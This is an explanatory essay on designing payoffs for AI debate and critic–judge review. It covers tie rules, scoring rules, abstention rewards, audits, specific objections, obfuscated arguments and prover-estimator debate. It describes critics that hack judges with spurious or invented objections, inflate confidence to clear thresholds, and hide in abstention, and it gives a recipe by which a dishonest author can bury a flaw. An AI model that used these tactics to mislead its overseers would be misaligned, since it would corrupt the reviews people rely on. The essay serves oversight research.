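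The probability in the formula is the chance that a program is correct given that the judge is undecided. It can differ from the share of all programs that are correct, because an undecided ruling is evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on the critic. In a set of 1,000 programs, with 900 correct and 100 flawed, a critic that objects to every program leaves the judge undecided on 675 correct programs and 60 flawed ones, at the odds given above. An undecided program is then about 92% likely to be correct, slightly more than a program picked at random. If the critic instead objects to every flawed program but only one correct program in ten, the judge is undecided on about 68 correct programs and 60 flawed ones, and the probability drops to 53%.

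The default can change as a result. If false acceptance is three times as bad as false rejection, the threshold is 75%, and the operator should accept undecided programs reviewed by the first critic but reject those reviewed by the second. An undecided ruling is nearly meaningless when the critic almost never concedes, as with the trained critics. An operator who changes the critic's payoffs should work out the default again, because the new payoffs will change how often the critic objects to sound work.

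### Punishing both sides for confusion

Since either side can benefit from confusion, one remedy is to make both lose when the judge cannot decide, but Kovarik argues that this would silence honest critics. In an example that Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but doing so becomes counterproductive if confusion makes both sides lose.

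Kovarik gives no starting odds, so suppose the critic has an even chance of winning if it says nothing. Pointing out the flaw raises this to 55% when the judge can follow the argument, but one time in ten the judge cannot. The critic therefore wins outright 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, of the time. It does slightly better by staying silent if confusion counts as a loss, but it should speak if confusion counts as half a win, because its expected score is then 0.545.

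This result depends on how the 5% gain is defined and on the critic's starting chance of winning. If the gain already allows for confusion, the critic wins 55% of the time by speaking, so it should speak even when confusion counts as an ordinary loss. If the gain doesn't allow for confusion, the critic should still speak when its starting chance is below 45%. The penalty therefore mostly deters critics that already have a fair chance of winning.

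The effect is clearer when critics can pass without penalty. If the critic loses a full point for an undecided ruling, its expected gain of 0.20 from reporting the missing lock becomes an expected loss of 0.40. The critic will not report the flaw, even though it is real and the judge is three times as likely to uphold the objection as to overrule it.

Demski agreed that an extra penalty for unclear debates can discourage honest objections. The essay's payoffs contain no such penalty, because an unconvincing statement scores the same as a concession. However, the critic would lose 2 points if the author's next reply were convincing. By Demski's rough estimate, an honest objection must be more than twice as likely to succeed as a false reply to it to be worth making. If the critic has a 30% chance of convincing the judge about the missing lock, the author's chance of convincing the judge with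 a false reply must be below 15%.

The example shows that it is a mistake to penalize the critic heavily when the judge cannot decide, but it does not rule out a payoff of zero or even a small penalty. It does not establish Kovarik's broader claim about every departure from zero-sum payoffs.

### Judges that do not notice their own doubt

All of these payoffs depend on the judge admitting that it doesn't know. In the comments on Demski's essay, Rohin Shah suggested letting the judge answer "I don't know", in which case the two sides would split the reward or get none. He was discussing problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, which computer scientists call NP. An author who knows the judge can give this answer has a reason to supply a solution the judge can check, because an uncheckable one would get little or no reward.

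Demski replied with the example of a person using an AI adviser to find a short delivery route. The person could check a proposed route just by adding up the distances, but approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without doing so. Demski admitted that the example was a little absurd but noted that experiments had found similar effects.

A judge like this would never use the third ruling, "undecided", because it has no doubt. That ruling helps against vague objections that leave the judge visibly stuck, but it protects much less against intimidation or an invented quotation, which make the judge sure of the wrong thing.

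### Another round, a better judge or the opposite order

An operator can try to resolve a tie instead of settling it by a fixed rule, and the option that takes the least effort is another round of argument. Suppose that round settles half of the undecided cases, and 90% of those decisions are correct. If the remaining ties go to the author, the program with the missing lock gets through 43% of the time instead of 70%, while false rejections of the correct program rise only from 5% to about 9%. But more than a third of the reviews of the correct program still end undecided, so the operator also needs a default rule.

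More rounds help only if the argument gets closer to something the judge can check. A reader of Demski's essay imagined speeches of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes, each a convincing answer to the one before, so that whoever speaks last wins after two and a half hours. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to name the strongest check that would distinguish the two sides' accounts. For the bank program, the judge might ask whether any other transfer can read the balance between two particular lines. The debaters would then have to answer that question in the additional round.

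The operator should also avoid rewarding the critic just for reaching the extra round. *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2010) describes this problem in ice hockey. In the 1999/2000 season the National Hockey League, worried that ties were putting off spectators, began giving one point to teams that lost in overtime, while teams that lost in normal time still got none. Fewer games ended in ties, but more went to overtime.

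Escalation sends undecided cases to a better judge, such as an engineer with time to test the program. If this judge is right 90% of the time and the critic still gains or loses 1 on each ruling, the vague objection's average payoff falls from −0.15 to −0.75, while the payoff for reporting the missing lock rises from 0.20 to 0.68. But escalating every undecided case takes a lot of the engineer's time, since vague objections to 1,000 correct programs would send 750 of them to the engineer. Escalating a random one in five reduces this to 150, and still lowers the vague objection's payoff to −0.27 and raises the payoff for reporting the missing lock to about 0.30. The critic must not be able to tell which cases the engineer will see.

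An operator can also use the audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend to decide earlier which work a weak judge should handle. This would keep some cases that the judge cannot decide from reaching it, but if nobody is more capable than the AI author and critic, there may be no better judge to send them to.

The remaining option detects ties by having the judge read the same exchange twice, the second time with the speakers in reverse order. If the ruling changes, the operator calls a tie. For example, a judge might be right in 60% of cases whatever the order, wrong in 10% whatever the order, and side with the last speaker in the other 30%. If the critic always speaks last, this judge rejects the correct program 40% of the time. Reading both orders cuts that to 10% and turns the other 30% into ties.

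If those ties go to the author, however, the judge also accepts the flawed program 40% of the time, compared with 10% when the critic always speaks last. Reversing the order reveals the judge's bias toward the last speaker, but it doesn't settle who should win a tie. It also suits simultaneous statements better than rebuttals, because a reply makes little sense before the objection it answers. And the test will miss a harsh objection that sways the judge whether it comes first or last, because the ruling will be the same both times.

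### Draws in training experiments

No published training run compares these rules. The closest evidence comes from preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, in which allowing draws did no better than training without a critic. They describe these trials in one sentence, give no figures, and do not say who could declare a draw or how draws were rewarded.

Their conclusion that author and critic must train together fits the trials with unchanging critics, which they report in the same sentence, but it doesn't explain why the draws failed. The draws could have failed for opposite reasons. The critic may have learned to confuse the judge if a draw gave it half a point, or the two sides may have stopped disagreeing if a draw rewarded them both well. The result is a reason for caution about adding draws to a training game, but it doesn't show which payoff an operator should avoid.

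The Qwen researchers gave their judge a three-way choice in the main experiment, and the critic still learned to win with spurious objections. They say they are unsure whether they defined the three rulings properly for this kind of game, and they suggest that changing the definition might reduce the judge hacking. This is plausible because the critic kept calling solutions incomplete, a charge that a judge can partly accept without finding any error. Requiring the judge to identify a wrong step before ruling against the author would have made that complaint less useful, though nobody has tested this.

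### What football teams did when a win became worth three points

Football leagues have changed the value of a tie for real competitors. In Spain, a win earned two points until the 1995/96 season and three points from then on, while a draw still earned each team one point and a loss none. Under the old rule, every match distributed two points, so the game was constant-sum and a draw split the total equally. Under the new rule, a draw distributes two points instead of three, a mild version of the joint penalty that Kovarik warned about.

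The leagues wanted more attacking play. Suppose a team is level and considering an all-out attack that will end in either a win or a loss. The attack is worthwhile under the new rule if the team's chance of winning is better than a third, whereas the old rule required a better than 50% chance.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared teams before and after the change, using the same teams' behavior in a competition with unchanged incentives as a control. Teams put more effort into attacking and substantially more into sabotage, which Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, define as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. The two effects cancelled out, and scoring did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts.

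The points explain why leading teams changed most. Letting the opponent equalize used to cost the leader one point, and now it costs two, so a foul that prevents a goal is worth more. For the team behind, an equalizer is still worth one point. Del Corral and colleagues found this pattern in players sent off for serious or repeated fouls. In the last season under the old rule and the first under the new one, the rates per match were:

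| State of the match for the offending team | 1994/95 | 1995/96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Behind | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Del Corral and colleagues compared adjacent seasons because they doubted the earlier study's comparison. Its later season was 1998/99, by which time a new rule meant players could be sent off for tackling from behind. Their evidence covers only one season on each side of the change they studied. After controlling for the circumstances of each match, but without considering which team was ahead, they found no overall change in the likelihood of a player being sent off.

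Evidence from England suggests smaller effects. *Consumer Perceptions Matter* (Reade and van Ours, 2024) reviews earlier studies of the English league, which began awarding three points for a win in 1981. One study found neither more goals nor fewer draws, and another found an increase of about one goal in every ten matches. Reade and van Ours also studied a fifth-tier league that for three seasons gave two points for a home win and three for an away win. Draws made up 27% of its matches when every win was worth two points, 25% when every win was worth three, and 26% under the mixed rule. They conclude that the mixed rule did not affect results but reduced attendance.

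The studies of Spain therefore suggest that making a tie less attractive relative to a win can increase foul play by the side that expects to win, even if it hardly changes the number of ties. In a review, that side may be an author whose flawed program the judge is about to accept, and who now has more reason to discredit the critic. The small effect on ties probably carries over less well to review, because a critic can leave a judge undecided with one vague sentence, while a football team cannot force a draw when its opponent is trying to score.

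## Scoring confidence and abstention against the truth

A critic rewarded according to the judge's ruling gains from every false objection the judge believes. An operator can avoid this by waiting to learn whether the flaw exists and rewarding the critic on that basis. The truth might come from an answer key, from a failure months after release, or from an engineer who spends a week on the program.

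Scoring objections against the truth can separate the two bank critics. A score based on the judge's ruling can't, because their objections are identical. If a true objection earns 1 point and a false one loses 1, the critic that suspects the missing lock gains a point and the critic that invented its bug loses one, however the judge rules.

### Why an honest probability scores best

A critic rewarded this way can also state how sure it is. For example, it might report a 20% probability that simultaneous transfers in the bank program can lose money, instead of calling the program broken. A scoring rule then scores the report based on the eventual outcome. The rule is proper if the critic can't expect a better score by reporting something other than its real belief, and strictly proper if it expects a worse score from every other report.

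The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The penalty is (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the work is flawed and 0 if it is sound. If the critic believes that the work is flawed with probability *p*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*r* − *p*)² is zero only when *r* = *p*. Therefore, only the honest report has the lowest expected penalty.

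For example, a critic that believes the probability is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 20%, 0.20 if it reports 0%, and 0.65 if it reports 90%. Other rules that look reasonable can make honesty a worse choice. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, the same critic would expect 0.32 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for reporting 0%, so it would do best to report 0%.

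The Brier score also rewards the critic for looking for flaws. If 10% of programs are flawed, a critic that always reports 10% without reading them has an average penalty of 0.09, while one that reads them all and spots every flaw has a penalty of 0. But a probability alone doesn't show where the flaw is, so the critic still has to write an objection.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes the operator wants a decision instead of a number. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* analysed pattern-recognition machines that can reject an item, meaning decline to classify it. If the loss is 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong is above *d*. Suppose a misread address costs a postal service $1 and handing the letter to a clerk costs 10 cents. The machine should then read the address itself only when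 it is at least 90% sure.

Examiners apply the same idea when they deduct marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among such tests. With five options per question and a quarter-point deduction for a wrong answer, a blind guess scores 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 points on average. A student who can rule out one option gains on average by guessing among the rest.

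Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who wrote that paper, propose stating the stakes to AI models in the same way. The prompt gives a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that is right with probability *q* can expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is positive only when *q* is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, though the 2025 paper misprints it as 2. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

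Telling models the penalty for errors doesn't make them respond to it properly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models were offered credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. At the equivalent of penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

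The main problem may be how models act on their stated confidence, rather than the confidence itself. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence stayed much the same as the penalty for errors rose, but they kept answering even when that penalty far exceeded the reward for a right answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by contrast, Google's Gemma 27B was somewhat too cautious because it gave too little weight to its own confidence when the prompt set a threshold.

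*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that confidence targets and the Brier score are closely related. Suppose an operator offers a critic one bet at every target between 0 and 1. At target *t*, a true objection wins 1 − *t* and a false one loses *t*. A critic that reports probability *c* that a flaw exists takes every bet with a target up to *c*. Twice its total winnings is 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the flaw exists and −*c*² if it doesn't. This is the negative of the Brier score, plus one point whenever the flaw exists, whatever the critic reports. A critic expects to win less if it misreports its confidence, because overstating it means taking bets it expects to lose and understating it means turning down bets it expects to win.

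### Training with three-valued rewards

Several teams have trained models with different rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used +1, 0 and −1, which corresponds to a target of 50%, and compared this with a two-valued reward that treated abstentions as errors. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added a new reward. The top three rows of the table are averages from *TruthRL* over four sets of questions, with retrieved documents. The other rows are from *KARL* and cover one set, Natural Questions, without documents.

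| Model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Two-valued | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Two-valued | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | Three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
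| | Two-valued | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| | Three-valued | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| | *KARL* | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Two-valued rewards almost eliminated abstention, because a guess could only help. Three-valued rewards cut errors sharply but also lost some right answers, and they don't make a model safe at every level of risk. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, the *TruthRL* model's 44.4 right answers and 18.8 wrong ones per hundred questions would give it −12 points, worse than never answering.

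Gao and colleagues also describe an "abstention trap". The algorithm compares groups of attempts at the same question. Early in training, many groups that include an abstention contain no right answer, so abstaining looks like the best choice. In runs with small batches, the model soon abstained on every question. All attempts then earned the same reward, and learning stopped.

*KARL* avoids the trap by rewarding abstention only when every attempt that gives an answer is wrong. If any attempt is right, abstaining scores the same as an error. In an initial stage, half the questions also use a two-valued reward, to encourage answers. When the team used the two-valued reward for all the questions, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because later training had no abstentions to reward.

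*KARL*'s reward keeps more right answers, but it also encourages guesses that are likely to be wrong. A model that is right 20% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 83% of groups of eight attempts, and training penalizes abstaining in all of those groups. The ordinary three-valued reward did better than *KARL* on Qwen by the plain +1, 0, −1 score, with 6.8 points per hundred questions against 2.1. A critic trained with *KARL*'s reward would probably raise objections even when it had little confidence in them.

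### How training can erase the size of a penalty

An operator may want to change the target without retraining. An earlier attempt to teach one model many targets failed, and He and colleagues traced the failure to a common step in the training algorithm. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts abstain and the other four are wrong. With a penalty of 1 the rewards are 0 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 0 and −9. After the division, both groups become +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no extra effect.

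He and colleagues removed the division. Penalties for high targets then dominated training and made it unstable, so the team gradually scaled down the rewards at those targets. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. Changing the target did control the model's behavior, but accuracy at the highest target was still 9 points too low.

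The problem could be worse for critics. On a sound program, a critic can only pass or object falsely, so a group contains at most two different rewards. If every objection to a flawed program is true, groups for flawed programs also contain at most two. The division then removes the penalty's size from every group, and the critic learns to object whenever a flaw is more likely than not, whether the operator set the penalty at 0.25 or 9. Anyone who calculates a penalty for false objections should first check that the training algorithm preserves its size.

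### Scoring the critic's pass

An unanswered exam question earns nothing and does no further harm, but an operator may release a program because a critic passed it. Suppose the operator wants to hear about any flaw that is at least 20% likely. This corresponds to a confidence target of 0.2, which gives 1 point for a correct objection, deducts 0.25 for a false one and gives 0 for every pass. If 10% of programs are flawed, a critic that finds every flaw and makes no false objections averages 0.1 points per program, while one that always passes averages 0.

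The operator can keep the same threshold and make idleness costly by also scoring passes against the truth:

| | Work flawed | Work sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic objects | +1 | −1 |
| Critic passes | −3 | 0 |

If a flaw has probability *P*, objecting is worth 2*P* − 1 and passing is worth −3*P*, so objecting is better when *P* is above 20%. The careful critic still averages 0.1, but the critic that always passes now averages −0.3.

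### Scoring the judge's undecided ruling

The operator can also score the judge against the truth. If a right ruling scores 1, a wrong one scores −3 and an undecided one scores 0, the judge should uphold an objection when it is more than 75% sure that the flaw exists and overrule it when it is less than 25% sure. In between, it should say it cannot decide.

The range of probabilities in which a judge should rule "undecided" depends on what happens next. If an undecided ruling only triggers a default verdict, it has the same effect as ruling for that side. It is useful when it sends the case to someone better able to decide it. In the bank's safety check, releasing a flawed program costs $990,000 and delaying a sound one costs $10,000. If an engineer can settle the matter for $2,000, the judge should accept the program only when the chance of a flaw is below about 0.2%, reject it when the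 chance is above 80%, and refer every other case to the engineer.

A 75% target would therefore be badly wrong for this judge, even if it suited the critic, so operators should set the two targets separately. Scoring the critic against the truth also removes its incentive to confuse the judge, because it no longer gains anything from an undecided ruling.

### Hiding in abstention and aiming at the threshold

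A critic or judge can look reliable by declining to judge all the hard cases. A critic that objects only to obvious flaws may be right every time it objects but miss most of what the operator needs to know. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, the *TruthRL* version of Qwen2.5 abstained 91% of the time when it had no documents. Because abstaining can lower their measure of overconfidence, He and colleagues also report a total score that gives credit for right answers.

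A total score helps only if the payoff for abstaining is right. With a confidence target of 0.75, a critic that is 70% sure should abstain, but its abstention looks the same whether it studied for an hour or not at all. Penalizing missed flaws, including planted ones, makes abstaining riskier.

A critic can also exaggerate its confidence just enough to pass a threshold. Suppose the operator scores the critic with the Brier rule but sends the judge only objections with a stated probability of at least 75%, and the critic gains an extra 0.1 points when its objection reaches the judge. Exaggerating from 70% to 75% adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty. The critic will claim 75% whenever its real belief is between about 43% and 75%, because the added penalty is then less than 0.1.

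Drawing the threshold at random after the critic has reported makes this exaggeration much less attractive. If every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, each extra percentage point in the report raises the chance of a hearing by one point. The critic's best report is then five points above its real belief, capped at 100%, so a critic that believes 45% reports 50% instead of 75%. The critic does best by being completely honest only if the outside gain is removed, because a proper scoring rule guarantees honest reports only when the critic cares about nothing but its score.

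### Random audits

Finding the truth in every case usually takes too much work, so an operator can audit a random sample and give the critic a payoff only for those cases. If the operator audits each case with probability *q*, it multiplies the audited payoff by 1/*q*. A payoff of *X* becomes *X*/*q* with probability *q* and zero otherwise, so its expected value is still *q* × *X*/*q* = *X*. As with random escalation to an engineer, the critic must not know in advance which cases will be audited.

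However, auditing raises the variance. If the original payoff *X* has mean *μ*, the variance of the audited payoff is E[*X*²]/*q* − *μ*², where E[*X*²] is the average of the squared original payoff. Consider a critic that is 80% sure of each objection and faces a penalty of 3. It averages 0.2 points per objection, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If only 5% of cases are audited, an audited true objection earns 20 points and an audited false one loses 60. The average is still 0.2, but the standard deviation rises to 7.2.

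With full checking, it takes about 256 objections for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. With 5% audits, it takes about 5,200 objections, about 260 of them audited. Scaling the payoffs preserves the incentive but doesn't replace the missing information, so the critic needs about the same number of checked objections either way. Penalties of 60 may also destabilize training, as much smaller penalties did for He and colleagues. If every case has the same chance of an audit and the critic has no other reward, an operator can leave the payoffs unscaled and train only on audited cases.

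Scaling matters when objections and passes have different chances of being audited. Suppose the operator audits 20% of objections but only 2% of passes, and uses the payoffs in the critic's table without scaling them. The expected penalty for a missed flaw is then only 0.06, while a true objection gains an expected 0.2 and a false one loses the same amount. The critic will object only when a flaw is more than 43% likely, instead of 20%. Multiplying the audited payoffs by 5 for objections and by 50 for passes restores the intended threshold.

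### When an audit cannot settle the matter

The bank program with the missing lock loses money in about one of every ten million transfers. An audit that simulates a million transfers has about a 10% chance of detecting a loss. If the operator treats a clean audit as proof that the program is sound, a critic that is certain of the flaw gets its best Brier score by reporting about 10%. With a confidence target of 0.2, it would lose about 0.13 points on average by objecting. The scoring rule is still proper, but it elicits the probability that the audit will find the flaw instead of the probability that the flaw exists.

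A simulation of thirty million transfers would find the flaw about 95% of the time and largely solve the problem. For rarer failures, the operator could treat a clean audit as inconclusive and neither reward nor penalize the critic. This protects an honest critic, but it also protects one who bluffs about a sound program, unless someone can prove that no ordering of transfers loses money. Without that proof, any small benefit from being heard would make the bluff worthwhile.

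Other disputes, such as whether a paper's result is important enough to publish, have no factual answer for an audit to find. The auditor can only give an opinion, which the critic learns to predict. If the confident language that misleads the judge can also mislead the auditor, rewarding the critic based on the audit brings back the incentive to mislead.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

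Even with the true label for every solution, training may not produce a useful critic. Kenton and colleagues tested this on mathematics solutions in a separate trial, keeping the author fixed and training only the critic with the true labels. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well on unseen problems. In the other, they rewarded it for leading a fixed judge to the correct verdict, which meant defending right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones, and it improved slowly.

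The team suggests that the judge's rulings may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial view. It did not study the transcripts closely and leaves the cause open. The two rewards also measure different tasks, so the gap between their learning curves does not by itself show how hard persuasion is. An inability to recognise wrong solutions probably did not cause the critic's difficulty in the second version, since the same kind of model learned to recognise them in the first.

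Neither reward depends on the critic's reasons, so a critic can still earn reward by inventing an error in a wrong solution, as DeepSeek's verifier did before second-level review. The labels also cover only the author's final answer, so a critic loses reward for rejecting a solution over a real gap in its reasoning if the answer is right. To reward sound objections, the operator needs to know whether the flaw the critic alleges exists, and the critic has to describe it precisely enough to check.

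## Making objections specific enough to check

The critic can claim in one sentence that the bank program has "a subtle flaw somewhere", but to refute this the author must show that the program has no flaw anywhere. Testing the 138 billion possible orders of the steps in just two transfers, at one per millisecond, would take more than four years.

### What a specific objection contains

A specificity rule moves this cost to the critic. The judge considers an objection only if the critic says where the flaw is, why it changes the result, and what test would reveal it. For the bank program, such an objection might read:

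- Location: the program reads the account balance on line 212 and writes the new balance on line 219.
- Reason: another transfer can read the old balance in between, and whichever transfer writes last erases the other one.
- Test: start with $100 and let incoming transfers of $30 and $20 both read the balance before either writes. If the $20 transfer writes last, the account will hold $120 instead of $150.

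A tool that controls the order of the steps can run this case in under a second. In the correct program, the lock makes the second transfer wait and the account ends with $150, so the judge overrules the objection. Without the lock, the account ends with $120 and the judge upholds it. Both critics can still word their objections the same way, but the judge now has a test result that differs between the two programs. A penalty for overruled objections could not separate the critics before, but it now falls only on the one that invented its bug.

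The second critic may suspect that a lock is missing without working out an order of operations that fails. It can still say that nothing between lines 212 and 219 stops another transfer from reading the balance. Only the author of a correct program could answer by quoting the lock. The rule should therefore accept any test that sound work would pass and flawed work would fail, including a question the judge can settle by reading a few lines.

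A critic can also narrow an objection in stages until it reaches a question the judge can check. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one call to a software library, the programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

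A critic can word an objection vaguely and choose its meaning after hearing the author's reply. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to address this in their debate experiments. The operator saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of anything that happened since. An operator could ask several saved copies of the bank critic which two lines conflict. If each copy names different lines, the objection probably didn't refer to a particular bug.

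Specific objections can still be false, as when the critic in Arcadia Alignment's experiment miscalculated its counterexample. The rule makes the falsehood easy to discover, but only if somebody runs the test.

### A sound objection without a location

Sometimes an honest critic cannot say where the flaw is. Voevodsky's lecture *Univalent Foundations* (2014) describes such a case. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper implying that the main result of an earlier paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Simpson claimed to have a counterexample but could not point to the mistake in their proof, so it was unclear whether the error was in the proof or in the counterexample.

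Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. According to the magazine Nautilus, Voevodsky went through the details for years without much progress. He remained sure of the result until autumn 2013, when he accepted that it was wrong. By then, other mathematicians had stopped using the result, though nobody had openly challenged its authors.

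A judge who required every objection to locate the error would have dismissed Simpson's counterexample for fifteen years. A counterexample should therefore be enough on its own, at least for software, where the judge can run a failing input without knowing which line causes the failure. In mathematics, the counterexample may itself be a long argument that needs checking. Voevodsky eventually turned to proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

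### How an author can hide a flaw from everyone

Simpson's difficulty arose by accident, but Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can create it on purpose with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

One recipe uses only elementary logic. Suppose an author wants to defend a false statement F. The author picks another statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

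1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, claim 1 is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. So exactly one claim is false, and a critic that does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. The author can split each claim again in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, so each is 99.9% likely to be true.

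Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is so hard that encryption systems rely on the difficulty of such problems. A dishonest author can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The critic can show that one of these claims is false but not which one, because that would require information about the factors that it cannot feasibly compute.

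A dishonest critic can copy this complaint. When an honest author presents a proof that the quick test for primes works, the critic can say that some step must be wrong but that it doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate, because the judge may see that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. They found it harder to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones in physics. They could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and the honest explanations were also long and depended on many steps. Two honest explanations had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident.

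Random checks barely help with arguments of this kind. If the judge checks 50 of the 1,024 claims, it finds the false one about 5% of the time. If it initially thought the argument was as likely to be flawed as sound, 50 checks without an error lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 48.7%.

One reader suggested letting the honest critic claim that the argument was built to hide an error. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to convey. For example, someone who has worked on many physics problems may have a feeling that an approach will get messy. A judge without that experience cannot tell such a feeling from a bluff.

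Both versions of the specificity rule therefore have a drawback. A critic that must name the false claim can only guess, so the dishonest author escapes 1,023 times out of 1,024. If the critic only has to assert that a false claim exists, a dishonest critic can defeat any sound argument of the same length.

### Writing out every step

The rule can be strict without favouring the author if the author has to write out every step in a form the judge could check. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a 2024 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, that works this way. The author goes through the whole computation step by step, and the critic can stop at any step and call it wrong. The judge then checks only that step. The critic wins if the step is wrong, and the author wins if it is right or if the critic never challenges a step.

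Here the critic can always find the error by checking each step, but the full version may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version people could judge is too long for the system to produce. For software, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that the author would need documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

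Barnes and Christiano concluded that debates can be trusted only when a random search would find the flaw. A random search would find it if the argument is short, or if the argument is robust, meaning that it fails only when many of its parts are wrong. Two later protocols require the author to supply a robust argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. It states how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the author has to show where those estimates are wrong. The game runs as follows:

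1. The author states its answer, and the critic gives the probability that the claim under review is true.
2. The author says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The author picks the sub-claim where it thinks the critic is most mistaken. That sub-claim becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
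5. In the last round, the judge rules on one small claim.

The author earns points when a new probability from the critic, or the judge's ruling, contradicts the critic's previous probability, provided the author predicted the direction of the error. The critic loses whatever the author gains. The author also gets a small opening reward for agreeing with the critic's first estimate.

Suppose an author splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The author picks one and says that 90% is too low. The author gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so the average gain is zero. The author also gets no opening reward, because the critic's first estimate was that the whole claim is false. The critic therefore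 wins even when neither side can locate the flaw, in the sense that an author with a correct answer does better than this one.

The protocol protects a correct author from a bluffing critic only if the argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. This must hold for every *ε*, however the changes are correlated. A small *ρ* means that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the evidence. An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

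The effect on a bluff is easiest to see with a single split and *ρ* = 4. The stakes rise fourfold each time, from 1/16 on the opening estimate to 1/4 on the next comparison and 1 on the judge's ruling. The claim is true, but the critic says it has only a 10% chance of being true, which costs the author 0.9/16, or about 0.06. The critic now has two choices:

- It can give accurate probabilities for the sub-claims. These contradict its opening estimate by 0.9, and it loses 0.9/4 = 0.225.
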